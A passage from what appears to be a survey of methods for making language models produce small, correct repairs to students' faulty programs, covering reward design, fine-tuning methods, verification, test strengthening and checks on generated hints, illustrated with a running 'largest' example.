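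The researchers also tested the reward with parts removed. With correctness alone, the model's repairs passed for 73.5% of programs with new fault types, and its excess edit size was 0.189, nearly four times the figure for the full reward. With edit size alone, its repairs passed for 77.5%, with an excess of 0.070. This is close to the result for the full reward, probably because failed repairs still lost points. Otherwise, the model could have earned the most by returning the faulty program unchanged. Adding cognitive complexity to the reward increased the excess to 0.151, perhaps because most of these faults do not affect a program's branches or loops.

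#### A small change to the model

Zhu and colleagues also trained just an adapter, a small set of added parameters, leaving the original model unchanged. The largest adapter they tried did as well as training the full model, with a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess of 0.051. They conclude that making small edits is more a preference than a new skill. Adapters would suit courses with little computing power, since they need less memory to train.

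#### Real faults in Java

To check whether the preference holds for faults that people made, Zhu and colleagues used the single-method faults in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from open-source Java projects.

| Model | Passed before training | Passed after | Token edits before | Token edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.4% | 7.0% | 51.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.9% | 14.5% | 40.3 | 34.5 |

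In a programming language not used in training, edits shrank by about a third for the smaller model and a seventh for the larger one. But the models repaired so few of the faults in that language that these averages cover only the easiest ones.

### Rewards for repairing students' submissions

Koutcheme and colleagues trained models with their method, Direct Repair Optimization, on 690 student programs from FalconCode, a public collection of Python submissions from an introductory course. Each program was a student's last submission for an assignment and still failed its tests, so these were often the students who needed the most help.

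The method needs no known repairs and no larger model to supply examples. For each program, the model reasons about the fault and writes a repair, four times over. Each repair earns a reward with two parts. The first part depends on the tests:

- +1 if the repair passes every test
- +0.5 if it passes more tests than the student's program did
- −1 if it does not compile
- 0 otherwise

The second part is the repair's ROUGE score against the student's program, which is close to 1 for a small edit. It counts only if the repair passes every test.

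The next table applies the reward to the version of `largest` with two faults, a wrong starting value and a `return` line indented too far. The tests are [9, 4, 7], [1, 2, 3] and [-5, -2, -9]. ROUGE ignores indentation.

| Repair | Tests passed | Reward for tests | Reward for closeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indentation only | 1 of 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
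| Starting value only | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both faults | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| Repair C | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| Missing colon | none | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Each single fix earns half a point, however many tests it passes. A complete repair always earns more than a partial one, so the model cannot earn more by fixing less to keep its edit small. Repair C earns less than the small complete repair but more than any partial repair, whereas Zhu and colleagues' reward ranks it below a failure. Koutcheme and colleagues' order seems more sensible for students.

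The outcome still depends on the tests. If they leave out the list [1, 2, 3], correcting only the starting value passes both remaining tests and earns the full 1.96, even though the function still returns too early on other lists. With the same two tests, correcting only the indentation earns nothing.

*BoostAPR* (2026) rewards each patch in proportion to the tests it passes, but subtracts a size penalty even when the patch fails. This brings back the incentive to fix less, though a cap on the penalty limits the problem.

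#### How the feedback changed

Koutcheme and colleagues wanted to improve feedback, and they expected that learning to repair programs would also make a model better at explaining faults. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, then asked each to explain the faults, describe the fixes and give a hint without first writing a repair. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the feedback on 711 students' programs, and a criterion counted as met only if both judges agreed.

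| Criterion | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation covers every fault | 37.4% | 43.5% | 49.6% | 59.8% |
| Explanation names no invented fault | 55.4% | 64.7% | 69.2% | 74.1% |
| Suggested fixes cover everything needed | 34.5% | 40.5% | 39.1% | 51.6% |
| Suggested fixes include no unnecessary change | 25.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 38.7% |
| Hint is correct | 67.5% | 72.6% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
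| Hint does not reveal the solution | 67.8% | 71.9% | 78.2% | 88.3% |

Training improved both models on every criterion, even though it did not reward explanations or hints. Over-correction remained common, with only 39% of the better model's suggested fixes free of unnecessary changes. Writing a repair before the feedback raised this share to 45.9% for the trained Qwen model but made the trained Llama model's explanations less complete.

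Qwen did better when trained on feedback written by GPT-4o mini than with Direct Repair Optimization. When the Qwen model trained on that feedback wrote a repair first, 72.4% of its explanations covered every fault, and half of its suggested fixes had no unnecessary changes. Direct Repair Optimization therefore suits institutions that cannot or will not use a larger model's output. It ran on a single graphics card and took about eight hours per pass through the training programs.

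Koutcheme and colleagues used only language models to judge the feedback, and they warn that only studies with people can show whether it helps students. They measured the quality of the feedback but not the size of the repairs, so the effect of the closeness reward on edit size is unknown.

### Learning from people's own corrections

Online judges store many faulty programs along with the correct versions that the same people submitted later. These pairs show how people correct their own work, and several groups have trained models on them.

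An early example, *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023), fine-tuned CodeT5, a code model with only 220 million parameters, to correct faulty programs. The training data was 58,362 pairs of faulty and correct programs from an introductory Python course of 44 exercises on Aizu Online Judge. The system generated 100 candidates for each faulty program, tested them and returned the correct one closest to the original. It found a correct program for 91.95% of the faulty ones. The closest averaged 6.84 character edits, compared with 10.76 for the users' own corrections and 37.5 for the nearest correct program by any user in the training data.

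The comparison with people is biased in the model's favour, because the model's average covers only the programs it could repair and uses the best of 100 attempts, whereas each user made one correction. The developers also divided the pairs at random, so the model had trained on other solutions to every exercise in the test. Results are likely to be worse in a course with new exercises.

#### AdaPatcher

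*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaPatcher, which trains one model to find the fault in a program and another to repair it. The data come from CodeNet, a collection of submissions to programming problems. Each of the more than 50,000 examples contains a faulty program, a test it fails and a correct program by the same user. No problem appears in both the training and test data.

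The locating model receives the program with its execution recorded in comments beside the lines. For `largest` on [9, 4, 7], these comments would show `best` taking the values 0, 4 and 7, alongside the expected result of 9. The model then copies out the program with a minus sign in front of each line it predicts must change, which here should be `best = 0`.

The repairing model learns in three stages:

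1. It trains on programs with the correct lines marked, so that it learns to leave the other lines alone.
2. It trains on a mixture of correct marks and the locating model's own marks, some of them wrong. This teaches it not to trust every mark, which matters because a mark on the loop header of `largest` could otherwise lead it to repair B.
3. It trains on pairs of its own repairs, where it learns to prefer a correct repair with few changes to an incorrect one with more. An extra term in the objective keeps the preferred repair from becoming less likely, which ordinary preference tuning does not rule out.

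Zhu and colleagues had no records of running programs, so they tested only AdaPatcher's last stage on their programs, without its locating model. Its repairs passed for 71.8% of programs with new fault types, with an excess of 0.064. Reinforcement learning did better on both measures.

#### PAFT and tokens worth copying

Yang and colleagues' method, PAFT, gives extra weight during supervised tuning to tokens that the corrected program shares with the faulty one. Ordinary tuning weights every token of the corrected program equally, although most of them are copied from the faulty program. PAFT aligns the two programs by finding the longest stretch of tokens they share, then the longest shared stretches on either side of it, and so on. A mistake on one of these shared tokens counts twice as much as a mistake on a new token.

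For repair A, the alignment matches all 32 tokens of the student's function body, and only `nums` and the two brackets are new. Ordinary tuning weights all 35 tokens equally, so the three new ones make up 3/35 of the training signal. Under PAFT, they make up 3/67, so the model learns more strongly to copy the rest. PAFT also orders the training pairs from small corrections to large ones and trains the model to predict the prompt as well as the answer.

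Yang and colleagues trained on 1,535 pairs for exercises from beginner to contest level, using one consumer graphics card. They tested on real Java faults from Defects4J. The table shows results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Edit size is the average number of character edits in patches that passed.

| Method | Passed on the first attempt | Average character edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.8% | 142.9 |
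| No training, but the prompt asks for a minimal change | 8.3% | 148.6 |
| Ordinary supervised tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112.4 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 |

PAFT did best on both measures, although AdaPatcher kept a slightly larger share of the original lines (79.3% vs. 76.3%). The averages cover different faults because each method repaired different ones, so small differences in edit size mean little.

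Most of the reduction in edits from 142.9 came from ordinary tuning. Training on the prompt and ordering the pairs then raised the pass rate to 8.3% but increased the edits to 111.2. Giving copied tokens extra weight reduced the edits to 80.7 and raised the pass rate to 10.1%. Increasing that weight until a copied token counted four times as much as a new one lowered the pass rate to 8.2% and increased the edits to 106.9, perhaps because the model learned too little about the tokens it had to change.

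Supervised tuning did not collapse here as it did for Zhu and colleagues, even though the test faults were in another language and came from professional projects. The most likely reason is that this model was trained on corrections made by people, while Zhu and colleagues' model was trained on a short list of mechanical changes that it could memorise.

### Inserted faults and students' own

The experiments differ in where their faults came from.

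| Work | Faults used for training | Faults used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Inserted by the model itself | Inserted by people (Python) and by models (Verilog) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Inserted by fixed rules | Inserted by fixed rules, and real Java faults |
| Koutcheme and colleagues | Students' failing submissions | Students' failing submissions |
| *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* | Learners' submissions | Learners' submissions to the same exercises |
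| AdaPatcher | Submissions to programming problems | Submissions to other problems |
| Yang and colleagues | Faulty and corrected answers to exercises | Real Java faults and short faulty Java functions |

Ke and colleagues report the largest reductions in edit size, but their results come entirely from programs with inserted faults. Among the studies that tested on beginners' programs, only the 2023 one reports edit sizes.

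Inserted faults are also smaller than people's mistakes. Undoing one of Zhu and colleagues' faults usually takes a token or two, but in Yang and colleagues' training pairs, the median correction adds and deletes 11 lines in total, and 29% of corrections involve more than 20. A model trained only on tiny faults may make a tiny repair when a student's approach cannot work, as in the coin exercise. No one has tested whether this happens.

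Ke and colleagues' reward could also work on students' programs, because it needs only the faulty program and its tests. It compares correct repairs with each other rather than with a fixed size, so if the coin exercise needs a new algorithm, the smallest correct rewrite gets the highest reward. The penalty for larger edits would rarely apply to exercises that the model usually fails, but the reward for passing tests matters more there.

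The tests would have to be stronger than those many courses use. If no test contains an all-negative list, Ke and colleagues' reward is the same for repairs A and B, because each changes one line, and the rewards of Zhu and colleagues and of Koutcheme and colleagues are slightly higher for B. When a system chooses among candidate repairs, adding the missing test corrects the choice at once, but a model trained with weak tests will keep proposing repairs like B until it is retrained.

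These reinforcement learning experiments also trained only on faulty programs. Ke and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues discarded every altered program that still passed its tests, and Koutcheme and colleagues selected only failing submissions. The training data therefore had no examples where the right answer was to change nothing, which may make false alarms more likely. A course could add correct submissions to the training data and reward the model for returning them unchanged.

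## The intended correction and how to check an edit against it

Instructions, selection and training can make an edit small, but a small edit can still be wrong. The right edit is the intended correction, which makes the student's own approach work as the exercise requires. A course can check an edit against the exercise's specification, the teacher's reference solution or the student's plan.

### Three targets that can disagree

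The specification defines which inputs the exercise allows and what result each should give. The reference solution is one program that the teacher believes meets the specification. The student's plan is the method the student was trying to use, and the code is only partial evidence of it.

If the teacher's solution to `largest` also keeps a running best, repair A fits all three. If the teacher wrote `return max(nums)`, a system that copies code from the teacher's solution will produce something like repair C, which meets the specification but does not keep the student's plan.

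Dai and colleagues give an example in which the student's plan and the reference solution differ more. The student has to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, the longest rising sequence that can remain after deleting some of the numbers. Her program uses a greedy method with binary search, while the reference solution uses dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of the problem first and builds on the stored answers. Both methods can work, so the intended correction repairs the greedy program, and the reference solution is little help in finding it.

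In the coin exercise, the student's program is also greedy and the reference uses dynamic programming, but here the greedy plan cannot work. No intended correction exists in the strict sense, so a system that presents a rewrite as one misleads the student. Distinguishing the two exercises requires knowing whether a greedy method can succeed, which cannot be learned by comparing the program with the reference.

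The specification and the reference can also conflict. Suppose the exercise allowed empty lists and required `None` for them. Repair A would crash on `nums[0]`, and repair B would return 0. A reference solution consisting of `return max(nums)` would also crash, so a system that checked repairs only against the reference would not flag A's crash. If the exercise required 0 instead, the student's program would already handle the empty list correctly, and repair A would break that case.

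Sometimes the code does not reveal a plan at all:

```python
def largest(nums):
    return nums[-1]
```

This function returns the last number in the list. The student may have meant to sort the list first, may have assumed that the lists arrive sorted, or may have run out of time. Either sorting the list before the last line or replacing that line with `return max(nums)` would correct the function, and nothing in the program shows which fix the student intended. Gulwani and colleagues found the same problem in some of the repairs they inspected by hand. The only reliable check in such cases is to ask the student.

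### Given tests

Running the course's own tests is the easiest check. It rejects any edit that gives a wrong result on a tested input, but it doesn't show whether the edit works on other inputs or preserves the student's plan.

*Software Engineering Educational Experience in Building an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Fan, Noller and colleagues, 2023) compares a repair system's feedback with that of human tutors in a first-year course with 571 students. The system produced repairs that passed all the tests for 1,758 of 1,835 incorrect submissions (95.8%), and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the repairs into explanations. The researchers judged that 77.2% of a one-tenth sample of the explanations had the same meaning as the tutors' feedback. The others were not necessarily wrong, since a tutor may choose to explain a different fault. Still, the repairs led to the feedback a tutor would give less often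 than the 95.8% pass rate suggests.

Weak tests can accept very poor edits. *Verifix* (Ahmed, Fan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which just deleting functionality "repaired" about half of the faulty student programs when the tests were weak. Some exercises have hardly any tests, and one data science exercise that researchers used to evaluate feedback had only one.

### Added and generated tests

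The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes an optional procedure for strengthening tests. The software runs the tests on the correct solution and records which lines are executed. If a line that could contain a fault is never executed, a language model writes more tests, and the software keeps only those that the correct solution passes every time.

Suppose repair A is the reference for `largest` and [9, 4, 7] is the only test. The line `best = nums[i]` never runs, because the first number is already the largest, so the procedure requires another test. Adding [3, 7, 5] makes every line run at least once, yet repair B passes both tests. Line coverage shows that a line ran, but not whether it ran with values that expose a fault.

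A property-based test, which the procedure also allows, can close this gap. It runs the program on many random inputs and checks each result against a rule. For `largest`, the rule is that the result must occur in the list and no number in the list may be larger, which can be checked without a reference solution.

The choice of random inputs still matters. If half of the numbers are negative, a list of three is entirely negative one time in eight, so 100 such lists will almost certainly include one that exposes B. With ten numbers per list, 100 lists would miss the fault about 91% of the time.

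Keeping only the tests that the reference passes removes tests with wrong expected results, which language models often write, but it can also hide a fault in the reference. In the version of the exercise that allows empty lists, a reference of `return max(nums)` crashes on the empty list, so the software would discard the one test that shows the reference is wrong. A teacher should look at the discarded tests as well as the remaining ones.

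A teacher can also check the tests themselves by running them on programs already known to be right or wrong. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot software, did this with its checking software, which accepted the reference repair in all 592 checks and rejected all 1,480 wrong repairs. *RoboDx* also distinguishes equivalent repairs, which fix the fault in another way and should pass, from overfit repairs, which work only under the visible conditions and should fail. Even so, one hidden test had to be replaced because it had rejected a correct repair. For `largest`, a teacher would need only a few minutes to confirm that A and C pass and that B and the original program fail.

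### Proof of equivalence with a reference solution

A proof covers every input instead of a sample. Verifix, the tool that Ahmed and colleagues built for C programs, tries to prove that the repaired program always behaves like the teacher's. It combines the proof with the repair:

1. Verifix represents each program as a diagram. The points are places in the code, such as the start of a loop, and the arrows are the stretches of code between them.
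2. It matches the points, arrows and variables of the two diagrams.
3. For each pair of matched arrows, a logic solver looks for a counterexample, a set of starting values that is the same in both programs but leads to different values at the end.
4. If the solver finds one, Verifix replaces as few of the student's expressions as it can with expressions from the reference, and the solver looks again.

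When the solver finds no more counterexamples, the student's program is equivalent to the reference. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise that asks whether a number n is prime. The reference returns 0 if n is 1 and otherwise tries divisors from 2 upwards. The student's program starts its loop at 1 and does not treat n = 1 separately. The solver's first counterexample is n = 1, so Verifix adds the missing condition. The next is n = 2, where the two loops start from different numbers, so Verifix changes the student's 1 to a 2. It keeps the student's loop condition, `i <= n-1`, because that condition always agrees with the reference's `j < n`.

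Verifix took 29.5 seconds on average, and it reports when it has a proof. A course can also add proven programs to its pool of reference solutions. This is safer than adding every submission that passes the tests, as Clara and Sarfgen do, because a submission may pass the tests and still be wrong.

A Python version of this method would produce repair A if the reference started at `nums[0]` and looped from position 1. If the reference looped from position 0, the method would probably make changes A and B together, because matched variables must have the same values at matched points. Repair C is right for every list the exercise allows, but it has no loop to match, so the method could not prove it equivalent to either reference. The lack of a proof therefore doesn't show that a repair is wrong.

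Failure is also common. Ahmed and colleagues report that Verifix repaired more programs than Clara on their data, but it repaired far fewer in Orvalho and colleagues' test. Later work with language models has also left many programs unproved. In *Diversifying to Verify* (2026), proofs succeeded before any repair for 96 of 292 programs generated with the annotations a proof requires. Two rounds of repair with OpenAI's Codex raised the total to 154 (52.7%).

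Proofs are most useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for. *Semi-Supervised Verified Feedback Generation* (2016) describes a system that compares matching fragments of two solutions to a dynamic-programming exercise. One student's program in the paper uses a fixed-size array, so it can handle only matrices up to 101 by 101. Tests on smaller matrices would not reveal this limit.

A repair can also be proved correct against a written specification, but the specification has to be complete. Suppose a teacher writes only that no number in the list may be larger than the result of `largest`. Repair B satisfies this rule on every list, so a verifier would certify it. But its result is never below 0, so it is wrong when every number in the list is negative.

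*VeriEquivBench* (2025) guards against this by requiring proof that the code satisfies the specification and that the specification determines the code's output. The incomplete rule fails the second requirement, since it allows -2, 0 and 100 as outputs for [-5, -2, -9]. Adding that the result must occur in the list leaves -2 as the only valid output, which rules out B.

### Known repairs and later submissions

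Comparing an edit with a known repair shows whether the edit is in the expected place and whether it is larger than necessary. But the comparison can penalise a different correct fix, and it can't be made for a student's new submission, which has no known repair.

The closest substitute in a real course is the correct program the same student submits later, which is direct evidence of the plan the student eventually carried out. If a student who wrote the faulty `largest` later submitted repair A, a system that had proposed repair C replaced a plan the student was able to complete.

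This evidence arrives too late to help the student who produced it, and students who give up produce none. Others change their plan or copy someone else's solution. A student who has already seen the system's repair may submit it, so a fair comparison needs submissions from students who received no repair.

Later submissions also contain changes unrelated to the fault, such as new variable names. The benchmark's developers had a similar problem with known repairs that spanned several lines, so they kept a fault only if every partial repair they tried still failed the tests. A course could use the same idea to remove unnecessary changes from a student's later program before comparing it with the system's edit.

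Dai and colleagues' filter, which keeps only corrections that preserve most of the faulty program, is a sensible way to find students who kept their approach. But an audit based on the resulting pairs of faulty and corrected programs would leave out students whose approach could not work.

### A language model or a teacher as judge

A language model can judge things that tests cannot, such as whether two explanations describe the same fault. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for this and checked its judgments against those of two people on 1,390 pairs of fault descriptions from 189 programs. The model agreed with the people on 93.0% of the pairs but on only 67.7% of the verdicts for whole programs. Each program contributed about seven pairs, so errors on individual pairs accumulated. Most pairs probably described different faults, which also makes high agreement on pairs easy to reach.

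A judge with this error rate is accurate enough to compare two systems over hundreds of programs, but not to decide alone what one student should see. It also shares a weakness with the models that write the repairs, since a model asked to look for problems may report nonexistent ones in a correct edit.

Teachers can recognise a plan that the code only partly shows and decide whether a larger change would teach more. But their judgments also vary. Phung, Pădurean and colleagues had two experienced tutors rate each other's hints, and about 92% met the standard. Reviewing every edit would also take up much of the time that automation was meant to save. A teacher can use that time better by reviewing the tests, the reference and a few known repairs once for each exercise, and then reading only the edits that the automatic checks flag.

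### Whether the explanation matches the edit

A correct repair can come with a wrong explanation. With Dai and colleagues' full system, 91.4% of GPT-4o's repairs passed the tests, but only about a third of the faults it described matched real ones, and it named about half of the real faults. These figures rely on the imperfect judge described above, but its errors can't explain so large a gap.

Phung, Cambronero and colleagues (2023), in *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models*, test an explanation by having a model follow it. Their system, PyFiXV, first finds a small repair for a syntax error, and a model writes an explanation from the difference between the two programs. Another model then receives only the faulty program and the explanation, and tries ten times to correct the program. PyFiXV counts the attempts whose syntax tree is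 identical to the repair's, and shows the feedback only if the count reaches a threshold.

Teachers can raise the threshold if they want fewer wrong explanations or lower it if they want more students to receive an explanation. In the experiments, PyFiXV set the threshold using separate programs that experts had already rated.

Requiring an identical program works for syntax errors, which usually have one obvious repair. A logic error can have many correct repairs, so Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, check whether the explanation makes the fault easier to fix. Their method has four steps:

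1. GPT-4 writes ten repairs, and the system keeps the passing one closest to the student's program.
2. GPT-4 receives this repair and a failed test, and writes a detailed explanation and a one-sentence hint.
3. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that plays the student, tries to repair the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it.
4. The system shows the hint only if the explanation helped enough.

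If n₁ attempts succeed without the explanation and n₂ succeed with it, the rule is

```text
show the hint if  n₂ ≥ n₁  and  (n₂ ≥ 5 or n₂ ≥ n₁ + 2.5)
```

In one exercise, a student's program reversed a list in place and so compared the list with itself. GPT-4's explanation raised GPT-3.5's successes from 2 to 6, and the system showed the hint. In another exercise, all three of GPT-4's explanations were wrong. GPT-3.5 succeeded 8, 6 and 5 times without them and never with them, so the system showed nothing.

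The simulated student has to be weak. When GPT-4 was the simulated student, it often repaired the program despite a wrong explanation, so more poor hints passed the check. On short algorithm exercises, the share of good hints among those shown fell from 94.7% to 84.8%. Testing the one-sentence hint instead of the full explanation also worked less well, because the hint gives the simulated student less information.

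Neither check makes up for weak tests. If no test contains an all-negative list, an explanation that recommends starting the loop at position 0 will lead the simulated student to repair B, which passes the tests. The GPT-3.5 check also does not show that the explanation describes the chosen edit. An explanation that recommends `max(nums)` could pass this check while the system shows repair A. A course that shows both the edit and the explanation should also compare the simulated student's programs with the edit, as PyFiXV does.

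### What it costs to stay silent

Both systems give the student no feedback when the explanation fails the check. In these two studies, precision is the share of feedback shown to students that experts rated good, and coverage is the share of programs that get feedback. The first three rows of the table come from the GPT-3.5 check and the last two from PyFiXV, which aimed for a precision of at least 70%. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

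| Programs | Precision without the check | Precision with it | Coverage with it | Good feedback lost, per 100 programs | Poor feedback avoided, per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short algorithms (25) | 82.0% | 94.7% | 76.0% | 10 | 14 |
| A regular expression (24) | 91.7% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 6 | 6 |
| Data analysis (30) | 93.3% | 95.5% | 73.3% | 23 | 3 |
| Syntax errors, school students (240) | 38.9% | 76.0% | 31.2% | 12 | 49 |
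| Syntax errors, Codeforces (240) | 55.2% | 72.4% | 64.2% | 8 | 27 |

The check helps most when the unchecked feedback is poor. On the syntax errors from the school environment, it withheld about four poor explanations for every good one. On the data analysis exercise, GPT-4's unchecked hints were already about as good as the tutors' (93.3% against 91.7%), and the check withheld roughly seven good hints for every poor one. The first three sets are small, so different results on a few programs would change these ratios.

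Newer models write better hints, which would make withholding them harder to justify, though a course could respond by loosening the rule for showing them. For PyFiXV, even a perfect check would have reached only 47.1% coverage on the school programs at the same precision, because there were too few good explanations to show.

With up to three attempts instead of one, the GPT-3.5 check approved hints for 76% of the algorithm programs rather than 48%, with no loss of precision. Each attempt requires 31 answers from the models, however. Kotalwar, Gotovos and Singla (2024), in *Hints-In-Browser*, put the price of a hint at 1 to 10 US cents and note that students may wait more than 30 seconds. They reuse the closest passing repair and the rating criteria with small models that run in the student's browser, and show the hint as soon as the model has written it.

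When the check rejects every attempt, the student gets no hint, but the course can still show the failed test, and Phung and colleagues suggest that a tutor could take over. The students who get no hint are probably those with the most unusual programs, so a course should track whether the same students repeatedly go without hints.

### The checks applied to repairs A, B and C

A course could combine these checks as follows. Before the exercise opens, the teacher writes down which lists it allows, adds tests, and confirms that they accept a known good repair and reject a known bad one. For each submission that fails a test, the system then:

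1. runs the given and added tests on each candidate repair and discards any that fail;
2. tries to prove the remaining candidates equivalent to the reference, and notes which ones it can prove;
3. compares each candidate with the student's program, and flags it if it changes most of the lines;
4. deletes the student's loop from each candidate and reruns the tests, and flags any candidate that still passes, because its loop no longer does anything;
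5. chooses the smallest candidate without a flag, has a model explain it, and checks the explanation with a simulated student;
6. sends the program to a tutor if every candidate has a flag or every explanation fails.

Suppose the given tests are [9, 4, 7] and [3, 7, 5], the added test is [-5, -2, -9], and the reference starts its running best at `nums[0]`. The last column shows the edit that keeps the student's loop but changes the final line to `return max(nums)`.

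| Check | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C | Final line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given tests | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Added test | pass | fail (returns 0) | pass | pass |
| Proof of equivalence | yes | not tried | none found | none found |
| Lines changed | 1 of 6 | not measured | 5 of 6, flag | 1 of 6 |
| Tests without the loop | fail, as they should | not run | no loop left, flag | still pass, flag |
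| Outcome | explain it | discard | hold back | hold back |

The added test rejects B, and the comparison with the student's program raises two flags on C, though neither means that C is wrong. If A were not among the candidates, the system could ask the model for more repairs, and a tutor could decide to use C if none was better. In the coin exercise, every working repair would probably be flagged, which is right because the student's approach cannot be saved.

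The outcome would change if the exercise allowed empty lists and asked for `None`, because the teacher would then add the empty list as a test. A and the edit to the final line would both crash on it. Only C would pass, because it checks for an empty list and returns `None`, but it would still have its flags. The system would then need another candidate, such as `best = nums[0] if nums else None`, which passes every test and keeps the student's loop.

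## What students are shown and what they learn from it

Many feedback tools repair a student's program only to help a model write a better hint, without showing the student the repaired version. The size of the repair still matters, because the hint describes how the repaired program differs from the student's.

### Hints drawn from a hidden repair

When a student asks for debugging help, the course assistant in *Closing the Loop* (2025) runs the student's program to record its wrong output and has GPT-4o write a corrected version. It then gives all of this to the model and asks for a hint about one bug. CodeAid, described in *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (2025), also generates a corrected program but shows the student only a bulleted explanation. The system that Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025) used in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* first tests the hidden corrected program and discards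 it if it is wrong.

Phung and colleagues measured how much the hidden repair helps. Two experts rated GPT-4's one-sentence hints. A hint counted as good if it was correct, useful and easy to understand, and still left the student to work out the fix. The table gives the share of good hints before any automatic check.

| What GPT-4 saw | Short algorithms | A regular expression | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
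| Exercise and student's program | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| The same, plus a failed test | 72.0% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a failed test and a repair | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

Adding the repair improved the hints in all three sets. However, each set had at most 30 programs, so each gain comes from only about two. The researchers always used the closest passing repair, so the experiment can't show whether small hidden repairs lead to better hints than large ones.

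*Understanding Student Interaction with AI-Powered Next-Step Hints* (Birillo, Rostovskii and colleagues, 2025) describes the hint system in JetBrains Academy, a plugin for learning to program inside a professional code editor. A language model proposes the next change to the code, and static analysis (software that examines code without running it) keeps that change small. The text hint comes from the reduced change, so it also covers only one step. Students see the text first and can then ask for the code.

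### The feedback ladder

*Generating Feedback-Ladders for Logical Errors in Programming using Large Language Models* (Heickal and Lan, 2024) arranges the forms of feedback by how much they reveal. Its "feedback ladder" has five levels, and a teacher can start a student at a low level and move up if the student stays stuck. The table applies the ladder to `largest`, with example feedback that a system might draw from repair A or repair C.

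| Level | Drawn from repair A | Drawn from repair C |
|---|---|---|
| 0: verdict | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 1: test case | [9, 4, 7] should give 9, not 7 | An empty list should give `None`, not 0 |
| 2: hint | What does your function take to be the largest number before the loop starts? | Does Python have a built-in function for this? |
| 3: location | Line 2 | Lines 2 to 6 |
| 4: edit | `best = nums[0]` | A new function body |

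Only the verdict is the same in both columns. The system would show the test case in the last column if it looked for any input on which the student's program and repair C disagree, but that test uses a list that the exercise rules out. The hint from repair C leads to a working program, but the student may go on believing that 0 is a safe starting value. Repair B would produce a hint such as "Does your loop look at every number?", which is a fair question but leads the student to another faulty program.

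Heickal and Lan asked GPT-4 to write all five levels of feedback for 15 faulty Java programs from a university course, without a hidden repair. Ten students, teachers and researchers rated how well each piece of feedback matched its level and how much it would help. The lower levels got better ratings than the higher ones on four of the five exercises. At the edit level, which should show only the changed statements, GPT-4 often listed the whole program or wrote a new one. In the paper's example, the hint contains the corrected condition, although hints at that level should not suggest edits.

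GPT-4's feedback was better on programs that passed fewer than 20% of the tests than on programs that passed more than 80%. Nearly correct programs need only a small fix, so the feedback was weaker where minimal fixes are most useful. The raters agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.28, and two of them mistook nearly correct programs for correct ones.

### Completeness, perceptivity and selectivity

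Researchers who rate written feedback often use three criteria. Feedback is complete if it mentions every real fault, perceptive if it mentions at least one, and selective if every fault it mentions is real. The table applies them to the version of `largest` with two faults, the wrong starting value and the `return` line indented too far.

| The feedback mentions | Complete | Perceptive | Selective |
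|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults | yes | yes | yes |
| The indentation only | no | yes | yes |
| Both faults and the missing empty-list check | yes | yes | no |
| The missing empty-list check only | no | no | no |

Completeness is a poor standard for judging a hint that deliberately covers only one fault. Any form of feedback can be selective in this way.

The expert ratings on these criteria are out of date because they cover models that companies have long since replaced. *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues, 2024) reports an experienced teacher's ratings of GPT-3.5's answers to 150 help requests from an online course. The teacher judged 127 of the answers perceptive (85%), 82 complete (55%) and 78 selective (52%).

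*Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (2024) rated eight models on 57 short Python programs with one fault each. GPT-4o, the best of the eight, explained the fault correctly for 98% of the programs, but 56% of its explanations also included irrelevant or invented issues. Its suggested fixes were accurate for 93% of the programs but included unnecessary changes for 58%. These additions are a form of over-correction that appears in written feedback instead of code.

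There appear to be no expert ratings of newer models on the three criteria, and the available substitutes are weaker evidence. In Heickal and Lan's 2025 classroom study, GPT-4.1 judged 409 of 442 hints from GPT-4o mini helpful (92.5%) and only 9 incorrect. But models tend to rate generously. GPT-4 rated 113 of GPT-3.5's 150 answers complete and 106 selective, far more than the teacher did. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that models often score detailed, comprehensive feedback higher than learners do, so a model judge may favour the long answers that over-correct. Experts are also an imperfect substitute for students. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (2025), the two groups disagreed about hints often enough that the researchers extended the experts' criteria.

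### Why a small correction might teach more

A small correction can isolate a misconception. Repair A changes only the line that reflects the student's mistaken belief about the starting value. If a model makes repairs A and B together, the student can't tell that one of them was unnecessary. In repair C, no single changed line corresponds to the mistake.

A small correction also keeps the student's approach, so the student only has to understand one change to a familiar program. The direct evidence for this is what students report. According to *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Kurniawan and colleagues found in 2023 that novices often struggled to interpret a tool's repairs, which could differ substantially from their own programs. The students also valued learning where the error was more than getting a full repair. School pupils in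 a four-week design study, *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), preferred small hints to immediate solutions and were confused by unfamiliar syntax that was not explained. A beginner who has never seen `max` could have the same difficulty with repair C.

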